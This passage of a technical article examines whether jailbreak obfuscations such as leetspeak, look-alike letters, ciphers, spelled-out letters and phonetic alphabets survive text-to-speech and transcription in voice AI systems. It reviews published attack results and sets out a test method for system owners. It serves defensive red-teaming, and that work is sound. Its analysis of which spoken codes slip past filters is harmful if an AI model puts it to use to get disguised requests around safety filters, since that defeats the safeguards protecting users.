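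Arigala, Gangwar and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel-TTS*, came closest to testing the disguises themselves. They trained an ordinary TTS model on 585 hours of English speech, with transcripts that used only 75 different characters. Then they gave it sentences in which they had replaced some letters with look-alikes or leetspeak digits, raising the probability of replacement from 10% to 100%. They did the same with Pixel-TTS, their own model, which converts each character into a small image before processing it. These are the word error rates in transcripts of the resulting speech:

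| Text given to the model | Ordinary TTS | Pixel-TTS |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Look-alikes, 10% probability | 26.7% | 5.0% |
| Look-alikes, 100% probability | 119.6% | 34.9% |
| Leetspeak, 10% probability | 15.4% | 9.9% |
| Leetspeak, 100% probability | 101.2% | 77.2% |

The rates can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

The ordinary model fails because it treats characters missing from its training text as filler, the padding that stretches a sentence to the length of the audio. "Gаrdеn" may therefore sound more like "grdn", which removes the disguise but also much of the word. Digits are probably treated the same way, since Arigala and colleagues list numerals among the characters missing from the training text. The speech can still sound fairly fluent. When every possible letter was replaced by a look-alike, the speech scored 3.2 on an automatic measure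 of naturalness that imitates listeners' ratings out of five, compared with about 4.1 for undisguised text.

Pixel-TTS does better because a Cyrillic "a" and a Latin one produce nearly the same image. Human readers merge the two letters in roughly the same way. Pixel-TTS does much less well with leetspeak, presumably because a 4 only loosely resembles an "A". The difference between the two designs is clearest with accents. Arigala and colleagues measured how similarly versions trained on four languages represented plain and accented letters, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was 0.989 for Pixel-TTS and −0.002 for the ordinary model, which had learned no general connection between letters such as "a" and "ä".

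These results come from one TTS design, and a commercial product that cleans up its input first could do much better. But they are a good reason not to assume that TTS reads a disguised word as a person would.

### Whether the reader or the recognizer removed it

When a disguise fails, it's useful to know which step removed it, because the two kinds of protection hold in different systems.

A written disguise, such as a Cyrillic letter or a zero-width character, can be lost when the text is read aloud. If it is, no speech model can recover it from the audio, including an end-to-end model.

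A phonetic misspelling can carry over into speech. Someone who says "gar-din" leaves a trace of the misspelling in the audio, and the recognizer has to remove it, as recognizers usually did with the Swiss pupils' "de". The protection depends on how well the recognizer does this, and an end-to-end model may process the odd vowel directly.

If the speaker pronounces "gardin" exactly like "garden", the reading step has already removed the misspelling.

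TTS complicates this because it can remove a disguise by garbling the whole word. If a researcher feeds "gаrdеn" to TTS and the final transcript contains nothing recognizable, the recognizer may have accurately transcribed garbled audio. In that case, the test overestimates the protection, because a real attacker could say "garden" and get the word through. Listening to the audio is the easiest way to notice this.

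It is often impossible to tell from the final transcript alone whether an error came from the synthesized speech or from the recognizer. *Complex-Text Robustness Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis for Low-Resource Multilingual Text-to-Speech* (2026) measured TTS quality by transcribing the speech and comparing the result with the original text. Numbers and dates still caused substantial errors after the scoring allowed for different formats. Its review of individual cases found that the error rate combined real TTS mistakes with errors caused by the recognizer's number formatting, by mixed scripts and occasionally by repeated or invented text.

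### Reading text back from a picture

The many-to-one argument also applies to text-only systems. Software draws the user's message as an image, then converts the image back to text with optical character recognition (OCR). The filter and the model receive only the OCR output, so strings that look identical should reach them as the same string.

Boucher and three of his co-authors had proposed this OCR defence in earlier work, and it did well at first. They tested it on an English-to-French translation model, with 500 disguised sentences for each technique. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters or control characters that reorder or delete text, and most attacks that used look-alikes. It also reduced translation quality on ordinary text by 6.2%, because OCR sometimes misread undisguised words.

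OCR covers a different set of tricks from speech. "G4rd3n", "gardin" and "g a r d e n" all look different from "garden", so accurate OCR preserves them. Speech can merge the first two with "garden", but it also merges "flour" with "flower", which OCR keeps distinct.

Boucher and colleagues then defeated the defence with accents. Unicode has combining marks, characters that add an accent to the preceding letter. These marks slightly change the rendered image, so OCR has to interpret them. An automated search chose up to five marks for each sentence and where to place them, using only the model's outputs.

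With OCR in front of it, a toxic-comment classifier from IBM correctly labelled 87.6% of undisguised comments. Two marks pushed its accuracy below 50%, the level expected from guessing, and five reduced it to 31.8%. The quality score of a translation model that worked directly from images, without OCR, also fell, from 57.9 to 24.5.

People had little trouble with the same kind of text. Boucher and colleagues surveyed 194 people, who retyped accented sentences correctly 93% to 98% of the time. On six comments that the defended classifier got wrong, 94% to 99% of people chose the right label. The team picked the sentences by hand, so other examples might be harder. Someone who can retype the plain words can presumably say them too, so a person reading the text aloud would remove a disguise that OCR couldn't.

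Boucher and colleagues propose deleting combining marks before drawing the picture. They say this fully stops the attack, and they give a search pattern for finding the marks. But the pattern covers only 112 of the 256 combining marks they count in Unicode, and it leaves a ready-made "ä" alone because that is a single character. A defender would have to extend the pattern and split such letters into a base letter and a mark before applying it. Removing marks can also damage text in languages where they change a word's meaning.

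*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) explored three ways to handle look-alike characters without OCR: representing characters inside the model by their appearance, training the model on disguised text, and using rules to restore the original letters.

OCR also has a weakness that is more serious in speech transcription. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) found that changing a tiny fraction of an image's pixels could make Tesseract, a popular OCR program, misread words. An attacker who can only submit text can't choose individual pixels, because the defender renders the text as an image. Boucher and colleagues were therefore limited to accents. In a voice system, the attacker supplies the audio and can alter any part of it. Chen and colleagues jailbreak end-to-end speech models by adding sounds optimized for that purpose. This attack doesn't depend on spelling, so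 standard spelling doesn't protect against it.

The program that reads the text back also has to be trustworthy. *Invisible Threats* (2023) describes an OCR model with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. When the trigger appears in an image, the model adds invisible characters to its output, the kind the defence was supposed to remove. A speech recognizer with a similar backdoor could presumably do the same if its vocabulary, like Whisper's, allows those characters.

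## Testing how much obfuscation survives transcription

Most rows in the previous section's table are predictions that none of the cited studies tested. The owner of a voice system can test them by sending each disguised request through three arms:

1. Typed: the text model receives the disguised text exactly as written.
2. Spoken: a person or TTS software reads the text aloud to the complete voice system.
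3. Transcript: the tester copies the transcript from the spoken arm and types it into the text model.

The typed and transcript arms use the same text model behind the same filter, so any difference between their results comes from reading the text aloud and transcribing it.

In a cascaded system, the spoken and transcript arms should give about the same results, because the model receives the same words in both. If they don't, something besides the transcript is affecting the answers, such as special instructions for voice conversations.

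An end-to-end model produces no transcript, so the tester has to make one with a separate recognizer. The gap between the spoken and transcript arms then roughly indicates how much the model gets from the audio that a transcript would lose. The estimate is rough because a different recognizer might produce a different transcript.

Each arm also needs the same request without the disguise. The tester can then calculate, separately for each arm:

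disguise effect = harmful-answer rate with the disguise − harmful-answer rate without it

In an invented example, a disguise raises the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 45% in the typed arm and from 8% to 12% in the transcript arm. The disguise effect shrinks from 40 points to 4, so speaking and transcription removed most of it. A tester who skipped the plain requests would see only the 12% in the transcript arm and might attribute all of it to the disguise.

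### What to count

The tester should score the transcript and the answer separately. These are some possible transcripts of "How do I water a g4rd3n?":

| Transcript | Count it as |
|---|---|
| How do I water a garden? | Ordinary word restored |
| How do I water a G4RD3N? | Disguise survives |
| How do I water a G four R D three N? | Disguise survives |
| How do I water a gardin? | Disguise survives |
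| How do I water a guard? | Meaning lost |

If a transcript contains "gardin", the obfuscation has survived, because a filter looking for "garden" would miss the word but a reader would still understand it. Someone who hasn't seen the original request should judge whether the meaning is lost, since a person who knows the intended word will recognize it in almost any transcript.

Word error rate can't replace these categories. Scoring the transcript against the plain sentence counts "gardin" and "guard" each as one wrong word in six, or 17%, even though only "gardin" preserves the request. Scoring it against the disguised sentence counts even a correctly recovered "garden" as an error.

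For longer tests, software can do some of the sorting. *Broken-Token* divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens. Disguised text breaks into more fragments, so it has fewer characters per token. With all four tokenizers tested, the average for ordinary text differed clearly from the averages for leetspeak, Base64, reversed text, binary and a Caesar cipher (which shifts letters along the alphabet, as ROT13 does). But one disguised word barely changes the ratio for a long request. If a 180-character request normally takes 36 tokens and the disguise adds three, the ratio falls only from 5.0 to 4.6. The measure also can't detect lost meaning, because "guard" and "garden" are both ordinary words.

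The model's answer needs a separate label. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) used three labels: refusal, deflection (an off-topic answer that neither refuses nor helps) and jailbroken. Two people labelled 180 answers and agreed on 87%. In 21 of their 24 disagreements, one person chose deflection and the other chose jailbroken, and in none did one choose refusal and the other jailbroken. A tester can therefore trust refusal counts more than the distinction between a useless answer and a slightly harmful one.

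Ceccatelli and colleagues counted an empty answer as a refusal. In a voice system it's better to count empty answers separately, because the recognizer may just have produced no text.

Combining the two labels helps explain each result:

- If the recognizer restored the word and the model refused, standard spelling may have helped. The typed arm can confirm this if the same disguise got a harmful answer there.
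- If the disguise survived and the model still refused, the model or the filter coped with it unaided.
- If the meaning was lost and the answer was off-topic, the attack failed this time, but a clearer speaker might succeed.
- If the recognizer restored the word and the model gave a harmful answer, the plain request was enough, and standard spelling didn't help.

### Controls that change the result

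A tester can start with a harmless version of the test, in which the owner tells the text model to refuse questions about gardens, adds "garden" to the filter's list and runs all three arms. This exposes mistakes in the setup and shows which disguises reach the filter. It doesn't show how the model's safety training handles a disguised harmful request, because a temporary rule about gardens isn't part of that training.

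The spoken arm should include human readers as well as TTS, and someone should listen to the recordings for words that TTS has garbled. Using more than one accent is also useful. In *JALMBench*, a benchmark of spoken and typed jailbreaks, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that non-American accents tended to raise attack success rates. The tester should also save the recognizer's raw output, before any software changes the numbers or punctuation.

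Every arm needs the same number of attempts per request. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 2%, ten attempts give an 18% chance of at least one success, and 500 make success nearly certain. A test with one typed attempt and ten spoken ones could therefore make speech look more dangerous even if speech itself didn't help the attacker. Reporting the share of attempts that succeed, as well as the share of requests, avoids this confusion.

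Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to mistake a refusal for a successful jailbreak. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade answers, and a human check of 180 answers found a false-positive rate of 1.7%. If each refusal had an independent 1.7% chance of being wrongly flagged, then after ten attempts the judge would have flagged about 16% of the requests that the model always refused. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried each request thousands of times in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* and reviewed every flagged answer by hand.

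Small tests have wide margins of error. With 50 requests and a measured rate of 24%, the 95% margin is about 12 percentage points either way. Zero successes in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Using the same requests in every arm helps because the tester can compare results request by request.

### The nearest published measurement

A limited search found no study that ran this test on disguised words. The closest is a preliminary experiment that Chen and colleagues ran before building their own audio attack. It tested typed and spoken input but not transcripts.

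They took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and tried each one plain and with five kinds of text attack:

- Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds a suffix, a string of tokens after the request. An algorithm repeatedly swaps tokens in the suffix and keeps the swaps that make a harmful answer likelier. The result is usually gibberish.
- DeepInception puts the request inside nested stories with several characters.
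- DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", tells the model to play a character without rules.
- The In-Context Attack (ICA) first shows the model examples of harmful questions with answers.
- The multilingual attack translates the request into other languages.

Chen and colleagues typed these prompts into four models and also voiced them with a TTS toolkit called Coqui. FunAudioLLM is a cascaded system, and the other three models are end-to-end. They tried each prompt ten times and counted it as a success if at least one answer was harmful, according to an automatic classifier. These are the attack success rates, as shares of requests, with the typed result before the arrow and the spoken result after it:

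| Attack | FunAudioLLM (cascaded) | Qwen2-Audio | Mini-Omni | SpeechGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10% → 24% | 2% → 4% | 2% → 18% | 40% → 16% |
| GCG suffix | 49% → 15% | 8% → 19% | 16% → 19% | 40% → 35% |
| DeepInception | 96% → 92% | 86% → 58% | 12% → 0% | 56% → 4% |
| DAN | 98% → 98% | 100% → 0% | 18% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| ICA | 68% → 96% | 14% → 0% | 18% → 0% | 70% → 0% |
| Multilingual | 100% → 82% | 100% → 2% | 2% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

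Any share of 50 requests is an even percentage, so Chen and colleagues presumably counted or averaged the GCG results some other way.

On the cascaded system, the suffix had a disguise effect of 39 points when typed (49% minus 10%) and −9 points when spoken (15% minus 24%), so the spoken suffix was no better than no suffix. The other four attacks averaged 91% typed and 92% spoken.

The test needs plain requests as a control because speaking a request may itself raise the success rate. Speaking plain requests to FunAudioLLM raised their success rate from 10% to 24%, even though its text model received only a transcript. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise from TTS and transcription may affect the text model's safeguards. The difference is only seven requests, but Peng and colleagues also found a higher success rate for speech, 21.5% compared with 17.0% for typing, using 246 plain requests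 on 12 models. Voice may therefore make a system slightly less safe even while transcription removes obfuscation.

### Why the suffixes failed and the stories worked

Chen and colleagues then found that, on average, 7% of a suffix was punctuation, which TTS doesn't pronounce. They also transcribed the spoken suffixes with Whisper large v3, as a stand-in for the recognizer in a cascade, and measured a word error rate of 49% against the original text. They conclude that the attack depends on punctuation and on invented words, which a recognizer tends to replace with real ones.

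A suffix is also fragile because the algorithm chose its tokens to work together. If a 20-word suffix worked only when every word survived, and each word had an independent 95% chance of surviving, the whole suffix would get through 36% of the time. At 51% per word, which roughly matches the measured error rate, it would get through about once in 700,000 tries. Real suffixes probably tolerate some changes, so this is an extreme case.

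A story does not need exact transcription, because its characters, plot and request survive even if the recognizer gets one word in twenty wrong. DAN lost nothing on the cascaded system, and ICA did better when spoken, though nobody has explained why. The multilingual attack lost 18 points, perhaps because TTS or the recognizer was worse in some of the languages.

The end-to-end models had the opposite pattern, mostly because of the length of the recordings. The voiced stories, role plays, examples and translations averaged between 41 and 136 seconds, longer than many of these models can process. DeepInception was the shortest of the four and the only one that still worked well on Qwen2-Audio. DAN's fall from 100% to 0% on Qwen2-Audio is therefore weak evidence of the model's ability to refuse a role play.

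These models are the more useful comparison because the suffixes were not too long for them. Adding a spoken suffix raised the success rate from 4% to 19% on Qwen2-Audio and from 16% to 35% on SpeechGPT, but made almost no difference on Mini-Omni. Chen and colleagues attribute the contrast with the cascaded system to the end-to-end models' lack of a transcription step. If they're right, an end-to-end model can respond to invented words that a recognizer would have replaced.

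The 49% is an imperfect explanation because it comes from Whisper, not FunAudioLLM's own recognizer, and combines Whisper's mistakes with any that Coqui made. It would also be easier to interpret beside a rate for the plain requests in the same voice. Ceccatelli and colleagues measured 5.4% on their synthetic English speech, but with a different voice and recognizer. Typing the transcribed, damaged suffixes into the text model would have tested the explanation directly by showing whether they still worked.

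### From suffixes to "g4rd3n"

The suffix result partly supports the idea that transcription stops character tricks in general, since it shows an attack that relies on odd text losing its effect in a cascade. But the result may not extend to disguised words, which serve a different purpose from a suffix.

With GCG, the harmful request is in plain words, and the suffix only makes the model more likely to answer it. If the recognizer ruins the suffix, the text model still gets the plain request and can refuse it.

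Leetspeak hides part of the request itself. If the recognizer writes "garden", the filter can act on an intact request. If it writes "guard", the request may no longer make sense, but this error protects the system only until the attacker finds a better pronunciation. Both outcomes would look like failed attacks if the tester recorded only harmful answers.

Ciphers also differ from suffixes in that they can tolerate errors. ROT13 encodes each letter separately, so one wrong letter in the transcript damages only one letter of the decoded word. "Tneqra" with a wrong fourth letter might decode to "garxen", and a capable model could guess "garden" from context. If someone reads the cipher letter by letter, the recognizer also transcribes letter names, which are real words, instead of invented ones. The suffix experiment therefore probably overestimates how well transcription stops a carefully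 spoken ROT13 message.

Sound-alike misspellings such as "gardin" probably survive transcription less well than the suffixes did, because an invented word in a suffix may have no close match among real words and no sensible sentence around it to suggest a correction.

These results come from one TTS system, one cascaded product and one stand-in recognizer. A CTC recognizer might preserve more of a suffix than Whisper does, and another TTS system might read some of the punctuation aloud.

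### What other spoken tests add

The other related studies each leave out part of the comparison. Peng and colleagues tested four attacks on 12 models in both typed and spoken form, but all four use ordinary language, such as role play and persuasion. Their benchmark also includes an attack that spells one word aloud, but it sends the rest of the prompt as text, which a speech-only system wouldn't receive.

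Ceccatelli and colleagues came closer to spoken obfuscation. They wanted a spoken equivalent of text attacks that put symbols into harmful words, so they added invented words around the important terms and left every original word in place. The added words made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the original request's length. The average rate of harmful answers across nine models rose with each increase, as did the individual rates for eight of the nine.

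The important terms stayed intact, so this doesn't test disguised spelling. But it suggests that restoring the spelling of a harmful word may not be enough, because these models could receive the word as usual and still refuse less often because of the nonsense around it. In a cascade, the recognizer might turn that nonsense into real words, and nobody has measured whether those would have the same effect.

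One of the nine models, Audio Flamingo 3, worked much like a cascade in this study. It tended to describe recordings instead of answering them, so Ceccatelli and colleagues had it transcribe each request and then respond to the transcript. Deflections rose from 10% of its answers for single-language requests to 27% for requests that mixed two non-English languages, while harmful answers rose only from 24% to 28%. Much of the change probably came from lost meaning, which a count of refusals and jailbreaks would miss.

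Hughes and colleagues tested character changes and speech, but never together. Their Best-of-N method makes many random versions of a request and submits them until one gets a harmful answer. For text, it scrambles letters, changes capitals at random and replaces some characters. For audio, it takes recordings of people reading plain requests and varies the speed, pitch and volume, with background speech, noise and music. These are attack success rates as shares of 159 requests, after up to 7,200 attempts each:

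| Model | Altered text | Altered audio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% | 59% |

The audio result for GPT-4o comes from OpenAI's Realtime API. The models are from 2024. The text and audio columns use different alterations, so the table doesn't measure how much obfuscation scrambled text loses when it is spoken.

The control experiments help predict what would happen if someone read the scrambled text aloud. Hughes and colleagues also submitted unaltered text 500 times, relying only on the randomness in the models' answers. With the same number of attempts, altered text succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests, depending on the model, so the variety in the input mattered a great deal.

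Transcribing speech would remove much of that variety. "GARden", "gArDEn" and "garedn" might all become "garden" in a transcript, so thousands of typed variants would give the text model only a handful of different inputs. The attack would then be closer to the 500 plain repeats. This would protect considerably against Best-of-N on text, although a persistent attacker could still succeed occasionally through repetition.

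Altering the audio restores some variety. A faster or noisier recording might lead a recognizer to write different words, and an end-to-end model receives the altered sound directly. No single alteration raised the success rate by more than about five percentage points; larger increases came from combining alterations and trying thousands of times. Success fell almost to zero when the speech ran at more than three times its normal speed, probably because the models could no longer understand it.

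The successful recordings were also unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted the same audio, the median recording succeeded only about 2% of the time. Speeding up the speech by 10% before applying the same alterations made a recording about ten times less reliable. A tester who replays one successful recording a few times could easily conclude that the system is safe.

Results for GPT-4o's voice mode are mixed as well. Peng and colleagues found its audio version robust against most of the text attacks they read to it. But two 2024 studies that Chen and colleagues cite, *VoiceJailbreak* and *Unveiling*, jailbroke GPT-4o with spoken prompts. *Unveiling* used existing text attacks, while *VoiceJailbreak* wrote new stories with a setting, characters and a plot. These studies concern the wording of prompts, so they don't show how GPT-4o would respond to disguised spelling.

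### Do end-to-end models behave like cascades?

Billa found that Ultravox closely matches its cascade, which suggests that some end-to-end models might also remove obfuscation, but the details of the experiment limit how far this finding applies to jailbreaks.

Part of the agreement between Ultravox and a cascade comes from sharing a language model. On commonsense questions, agreement rose from 0.65 to 0.78 (where 1 is full agreement) when the cascade used the same language model as Ultravox.

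His hypothesis applies only when the transcript contains everything useful in the recording. He expresses this with a quantity called acoustic surplus:

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

A is the audio, T is its transcript and Y is the correct label, such as the topic of a news story. The mutual information I(A; Y) measures how much the audio reduces uncertainty about the label, and ΔI is the part of that information lost in transcription, I(A; Y) − I(T; Y). If ΔI is close to zero, the transcript is as useful as the audio, so a system that uses the transcript should give the same answers as one that uses the audio.

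That condition holds for a disguise that disappears when someone reads it aloud. "Gаrdеn" with Cyrillic letters sounds like "garden", so the audio contains no extra information. The condition may not hold for an invented word or a string of letter names. If the recognizer writes "guard" when "garden" was recoverable from the audio, the transcript has lost information that an end-to-end model might still use.

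Most of the mistakes that Ultravox and its cascade share also don't show how either system handles a difficult word. In 81% of the cases where both misclassified a news story, the transcription was correct, so the error came from the language model they share.

In a more relevant error, both systems turned a question about a "mountie", a Canadian police officer, into one about "Amante", then chose New York City instead of Toronto. Ultravox apparently mangled the uncommon word just as the cascade did. Billa picked this single example to illustrate shared errors, so it can't show how often they happen.

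Qwen2-Audio is the only end-to-end model that both Billa and Chen and colleagues tested, and their results are consistent. Billa found that it behaved differently from its matching cascade, and Chen and colleagues found that spoken suffixes raised the attack success rate against it. Ultravox would be a better test because, if it processes speech as a cascade does, spoken suffixes should fail on it as they did on FunAudioLLM. If they work, Ultravox's agreement with its matching cascade on ordinary questions doesn't extend to strange words.

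Billa also tested the systems with other voices mixed in as loud as the speaker. A cascade built on Whisper lost between 0.5% and 4.2% of its accuracy, depending on the task, while the end-to-end models lost between 3.9% and 12.7% on two of the tasks. Two systems that agree in a quiet room may therefore behave differently in a noisy one. An owner whose customers call from cars or shops should run the spoken arm with and without that kind of noise.

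## Words spelled aloud, phonetic alphabets and spoken codes

A speech recognizer tends to replace invented words with real ones, so it may transcribe "gar-din" as "garden". Letter names, however, are already part of the language, and people spell surnames, email addresses and booking codes over the phone every day. A recognizer that turned those letters into ordinary words would be useless to them, so its designers want to preserve spelled input, which includes "garden" spelled aloud.

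### What a transcript of spelling looks like

If a speaker names the six letters of "garden", the recognizer could produce any of these transcripts:

| Transcript | Would a search for "garden" find it? |
|---|---|
| garden | Yes |
| GARDEN | Yes, if the search ignores capitals |
| G A R D E N | No |
| G-A-R-D-E-N | No |
| G.A.R.D.E.N. | No |
| Gee, a are Dean | No, and a reader would struggle too |

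Except for the garbled last row, these are different ways of writing the same sounds. Hyphens and spaces fit the audio equally well, so the choice between them depends on the recognizer's training transcripts and any later formatting step.

Training transcripts probably include both joined and separated letters. Everyone writes "FBI" as one string although speakers say three letters, which teaches a recognizer to join them. But a transcriber who hears a caller spell a surname may well put hyphens or spaces between the letters, which teaches it to keep them apart. A phrase like "my surname is Garden, that's" is good evidence that a spelled name will follow, but it also gives the filter the whole word, so an attacker would leave it out.

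There is little evidence about which form real products use. A tutorial from the consultancy Perficient (2022) covers collecting part numbers with Lex, Amazon's service for building voice and chat bots. It stores prefixes such as DRL with a period after each letter, presumably because Lex passes on spelled letters in that form. This is one product from several years ago, so a system's owner would do better to spell a few words to it and read the raw transcript.

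If the transcript keeps the letters separate, the filter receives the same kind of text as in spaced-letter obfuscation, except that the recognizer inserted the spaces. The text model will often still recover the words, since even small open models can rebuild words from single characters. Rejoining the letters before the filter checks the transcript solves this problem.

Some products have a special mode for spelling. AWS's developer documentation page *Capturing slot values with spelling styles during the conversation* describes two such modes in Lex, "spell by letter" and "spell by word". Switching one on changes how Lex interprets the caller's speech. AWS recommends them for surnames that are hard to pronounce or uncommon in a region, such as "Xiulan". AWS's *Introducing spelling support in Amazon Lex* (2021) lists first and last names, email addresses, UK postcodes and alphanumeric codes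 as the fields that accept spelling. Callers can, for example, spell a name to distinguish "Chris" from "Kris".

A spelling mode deliberately overrides the recognizer's preference for standard spelling. This helps a customer called Kris, whose name might otherwise be transcribed as "Chris", but it could also let a caller enter "g4rd3n" in a field that accepts both letters and digits. If the operator then inserts the field's value into a language model's prompt, the recognizer does not protect that part of the prompt.

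### Letters that rhyme

The names of B, C, D, E, G, P, T and V end in a long "ee", as does Z in American English. E is that vowel alone, and the others differ only in a brief consonant at the start. If a cough or a poor phone line masks the start of "dee", the recognizer receives "ee".

B and P, like D and T, differ mainly in when the vocal cords start to vibrate, a clue that whispering removes. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) streamed dictation to eleven recognizers in *Beyond Word Error Rate* and found that whispering also causes some systems to drop words. Four left out between 26% and 32% of the whispered words, while the others left out at most 3%. The test covered ordinary messages, but a dropped letter in a word spelled aloud would do more damage than a dropped "the" in a message.

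"Garden" is awkward to spell aloud because G, D and E rhyme with each other, N sounds like M, and A rhymes with J and K. R is the only letter in the word that doesn't sound much like another letter.

In an ordinary sentence, the surrounding words help a recognizer choose between similar sounds. A string of letters offers less help, but it offers some if the letters form a word. After "G A R", a D is more likely than a T because "garden" is common, and a recognizer might use that. Cipher text has no such pattern, so nothing favors a Q over a U after the T, N and E of "tneqra".

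Phonetic alphabets replace each letter name with a longer word chosen to sound unlike the others. In the NATO alphabet, "garden" becomes "golf, alfa, romeo, delta, echo, november". "Delta" and "echo" differ in several sounds, so losing one consonant doesn't turn one into the other. The recognizer's bias toward real words also helps preserve the letters, because nearly all the code words are real. Even if the recognizer writes "Alfa Romeo" as the name of the car maker, the initials are still A and R.

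Callers also invent their own alphabets. AWS gives the example "M as in Mary", which can distinguish M from N. Each letter then reaches the recognizer twice, once as its name and once as the start of a word.

In the NATO alphabet, "garden" is transcribed as "Golf Alfa Romeo Delta Echo November". A filter receives six ordinary words with no odd characters, while the text model only has to read the initials to recover "garden". In this respect, a phonetic alphabet disguises a word better than leetspeak, which looks strange.

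*Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) offers a useful design for testing this. A synthetic voice read New Jersey license plates (one letter, two digits, then three letters) in the NATO alphabet, and the team damaged the audio with bursts of errors like those on a radio link. Human listeners, Google's recognizer and two sizes of Whisper then transcribed the recordings. The score depended on recovering the plate itself, not the code words. A tester could replace the plates with harmless words and measure how damaged the audio can get before a spelled word is no longer recoverable.

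### How well voice agents take down letters and codes

Companies that build phone agents have their own reason to measure this, because an agent that gets a name or booking code wrong can't help the caller.

*τ-Elicitation* (2026) tests how well voice agents collect items such as names, medications and phone numbers over several turns of conversation. The agents got 64.0% of easy items and 44.3% of hard ones right on a single try. Extra scaffolding around the conversation raised those rates to 87.3% and 71.3%. Agents got 46.7% of phone numbers right on all three tries, but only 3.3% of invented names and 1.7% of medications.

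The invented names are the closest of these to a cipher, because no dictionary contains them and the agent had no list to check them against. Reviewers also examined 81 failures that were the agent's fault and attributed 42 to transcription, 16 to faulty logic and 6 to the component that detects when the caller is speaking.

When callers mispronounced things, success fell by only half a percentage point, but the agents' requests to spell rose by 24 points and the calls took 26 seconds longer. An attacker may not need to explain why they are spelling a word if the agent has just asked them to.

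*τ-Voice* (2026) describes agents that failed to transcribe names and email addresses even when the caller spelled them letter by letter, which blocked every later step. Transcription errors accounted for 10 of the 43 reviewed tasks that succeeded in text but failed by voice in clean audio, and for 16 of the 48 reviewed failures linked to noise.

*EVA-Bench* (2026) measures how often an agent successfully authenticates a caller, and the results vary considerably between products. In conversations that ran to completion, a cascade using Whisper large v3 succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 94% for one using Deepgram's Nova-3 recognizer and 84% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-mini, which takes in speech directly. The two cascades also used different text models and voices, so the recognizer may not explain the whole gap between them.

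In the same benchmark, a synthetic voice called Kokoro repeatedly left out a letter when spelling the code "MEAL", so the listener heard M, E, L. It also dropped the K from flight SK915. If a test uses TTS to spell "garden" and the transcript has only five letters, the TTS may have dropped the missing letter, rather than the recognizer.

Some older evidence comes from audio CAPTCHAs, which ask a website visitor to type the letters and digits in a recording. *Attacks as Defenses* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2022) describes how attackers solve them with commercial speech recognizers. The attacker cuts the recording into single characters and submits each one separately, which improves accuracy. Software then corrects predictable mistakes, such as "too" for 2, and can also learn errors typical of a particular recognizer, such as "crown" for "two". Earlier attacks that the paper cites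 solved whole puzzles 91% of the time, and one reached 98.3%, while human users in another study solved fewer than half.

A speaker talking to a voice assistant can't submit letters separately, although pausing between them may have a similar effect. The text model can correct some transcription errors without special software. Given "gee, A, are, D, E, N" and a hint that these are letters, a capable model should easily recover "garden".

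### How often a code arrives intact

None of these benchmarks gives an accuracy per letter, so it helps to work out what different values would imply. If the recognizer gets each symbol right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that all n symbols are right is:

pⁿ

| Accuracy per symbol | Six symbols | Forty symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 13% |
| 99% | 94% | 67% |

Spelling "garden" takes six symbols, while a harmless 30-character request such as "How do I water my garden today" takes 40 in Base64, which encodes every three characters as four.

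A recognizer with 95% accuracy would usually transcribe one short word correctly, but it would fail on a whole request in Base64 about seven times out of eight. Raising the accuracy to 99% makes a correct transcription of the Base64 request about five times as likely, but improves the short word's chances by only about a quarter.

These figures are only a rough guide, because errors cluster in calls with bad lines. More strings therefore arrive intact than the formula predicts from average accuracy.

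The message may also not need to arrive intact. At 95% per-letter accuracy, "garden" gets through about 97% of the time if the text model can repair one wrong letter, compared with 74% if it can't. A caller can also repeat a code, and five readings of the forty-symbol code would give roughly even odds of at least one perfect copy.

### Spoken codes

The table shows the same calculation for several codes for "garden". The rate used, two spoken items per second, is a guess at a careful pace.

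| Code | What the speaker says | Items | All correct at 95% | All correct at 99% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter names | G, A, R, D, E, N | 6 | 74% | 94% | 3 s |
| Alphabet positions | seven, one, eighteen, four, five, fourteen | 6 | 74% | 94% | 3 s |
| Reversed, then spelled | N, E, D, R, A, G | 6 | 74% | 94% | 3 s |
| Morse | dah dah dit, dit dah, and so on | 14 | 49% | 87% | 7 s |
| Base64, with case announced | capital Z, two, capital F, lowercase y, and so on | 15 | 46% | 86% | 7.5 s |

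**Alphabet positions** avoid confusion between rhyming letters, and recognizers handle numbers well. But if software runs the numbers together as "71184514", the boundaries between letters are lost. The string has six possible readings, including "gkhden" and "gardead". Only "garden" is an English word, so a text model could probably still find it.

Mansoor and colleagues found strong tendencies in how recognizers format numbers. In their English scripts, Qwen3-ASR wrote 68% of the numbers that should have been digits as words, and Meta's recognizer did so for 47%. Two AssemblyAI models did the reverse, turning about 41% of number words into digits. In these cases the recognizers identified the numbers correctly and only the format was wrong. The same spoken code could therefore reach the filter as "7 1 18" in one product and "seven one eighteen" in another, and the text model could decode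 either.

Reversed words survive transcription better when the speaker spells them than when the speaker pronounces them. Spelling "nedrag" aloud preserves the order of the letters and takes no more effort than spelling "garden".

**Morse code** is poorly suited to speech. "Dit" and "dah" aren't common words, so a recognizer may write "did" and "da" or leave them out. Morse also uses pauses to separate letters. "Dah dit" is N, but with a longer pause between the two sounds, it becomes T and E. A transcript may mark that pause with a comma or omit it.

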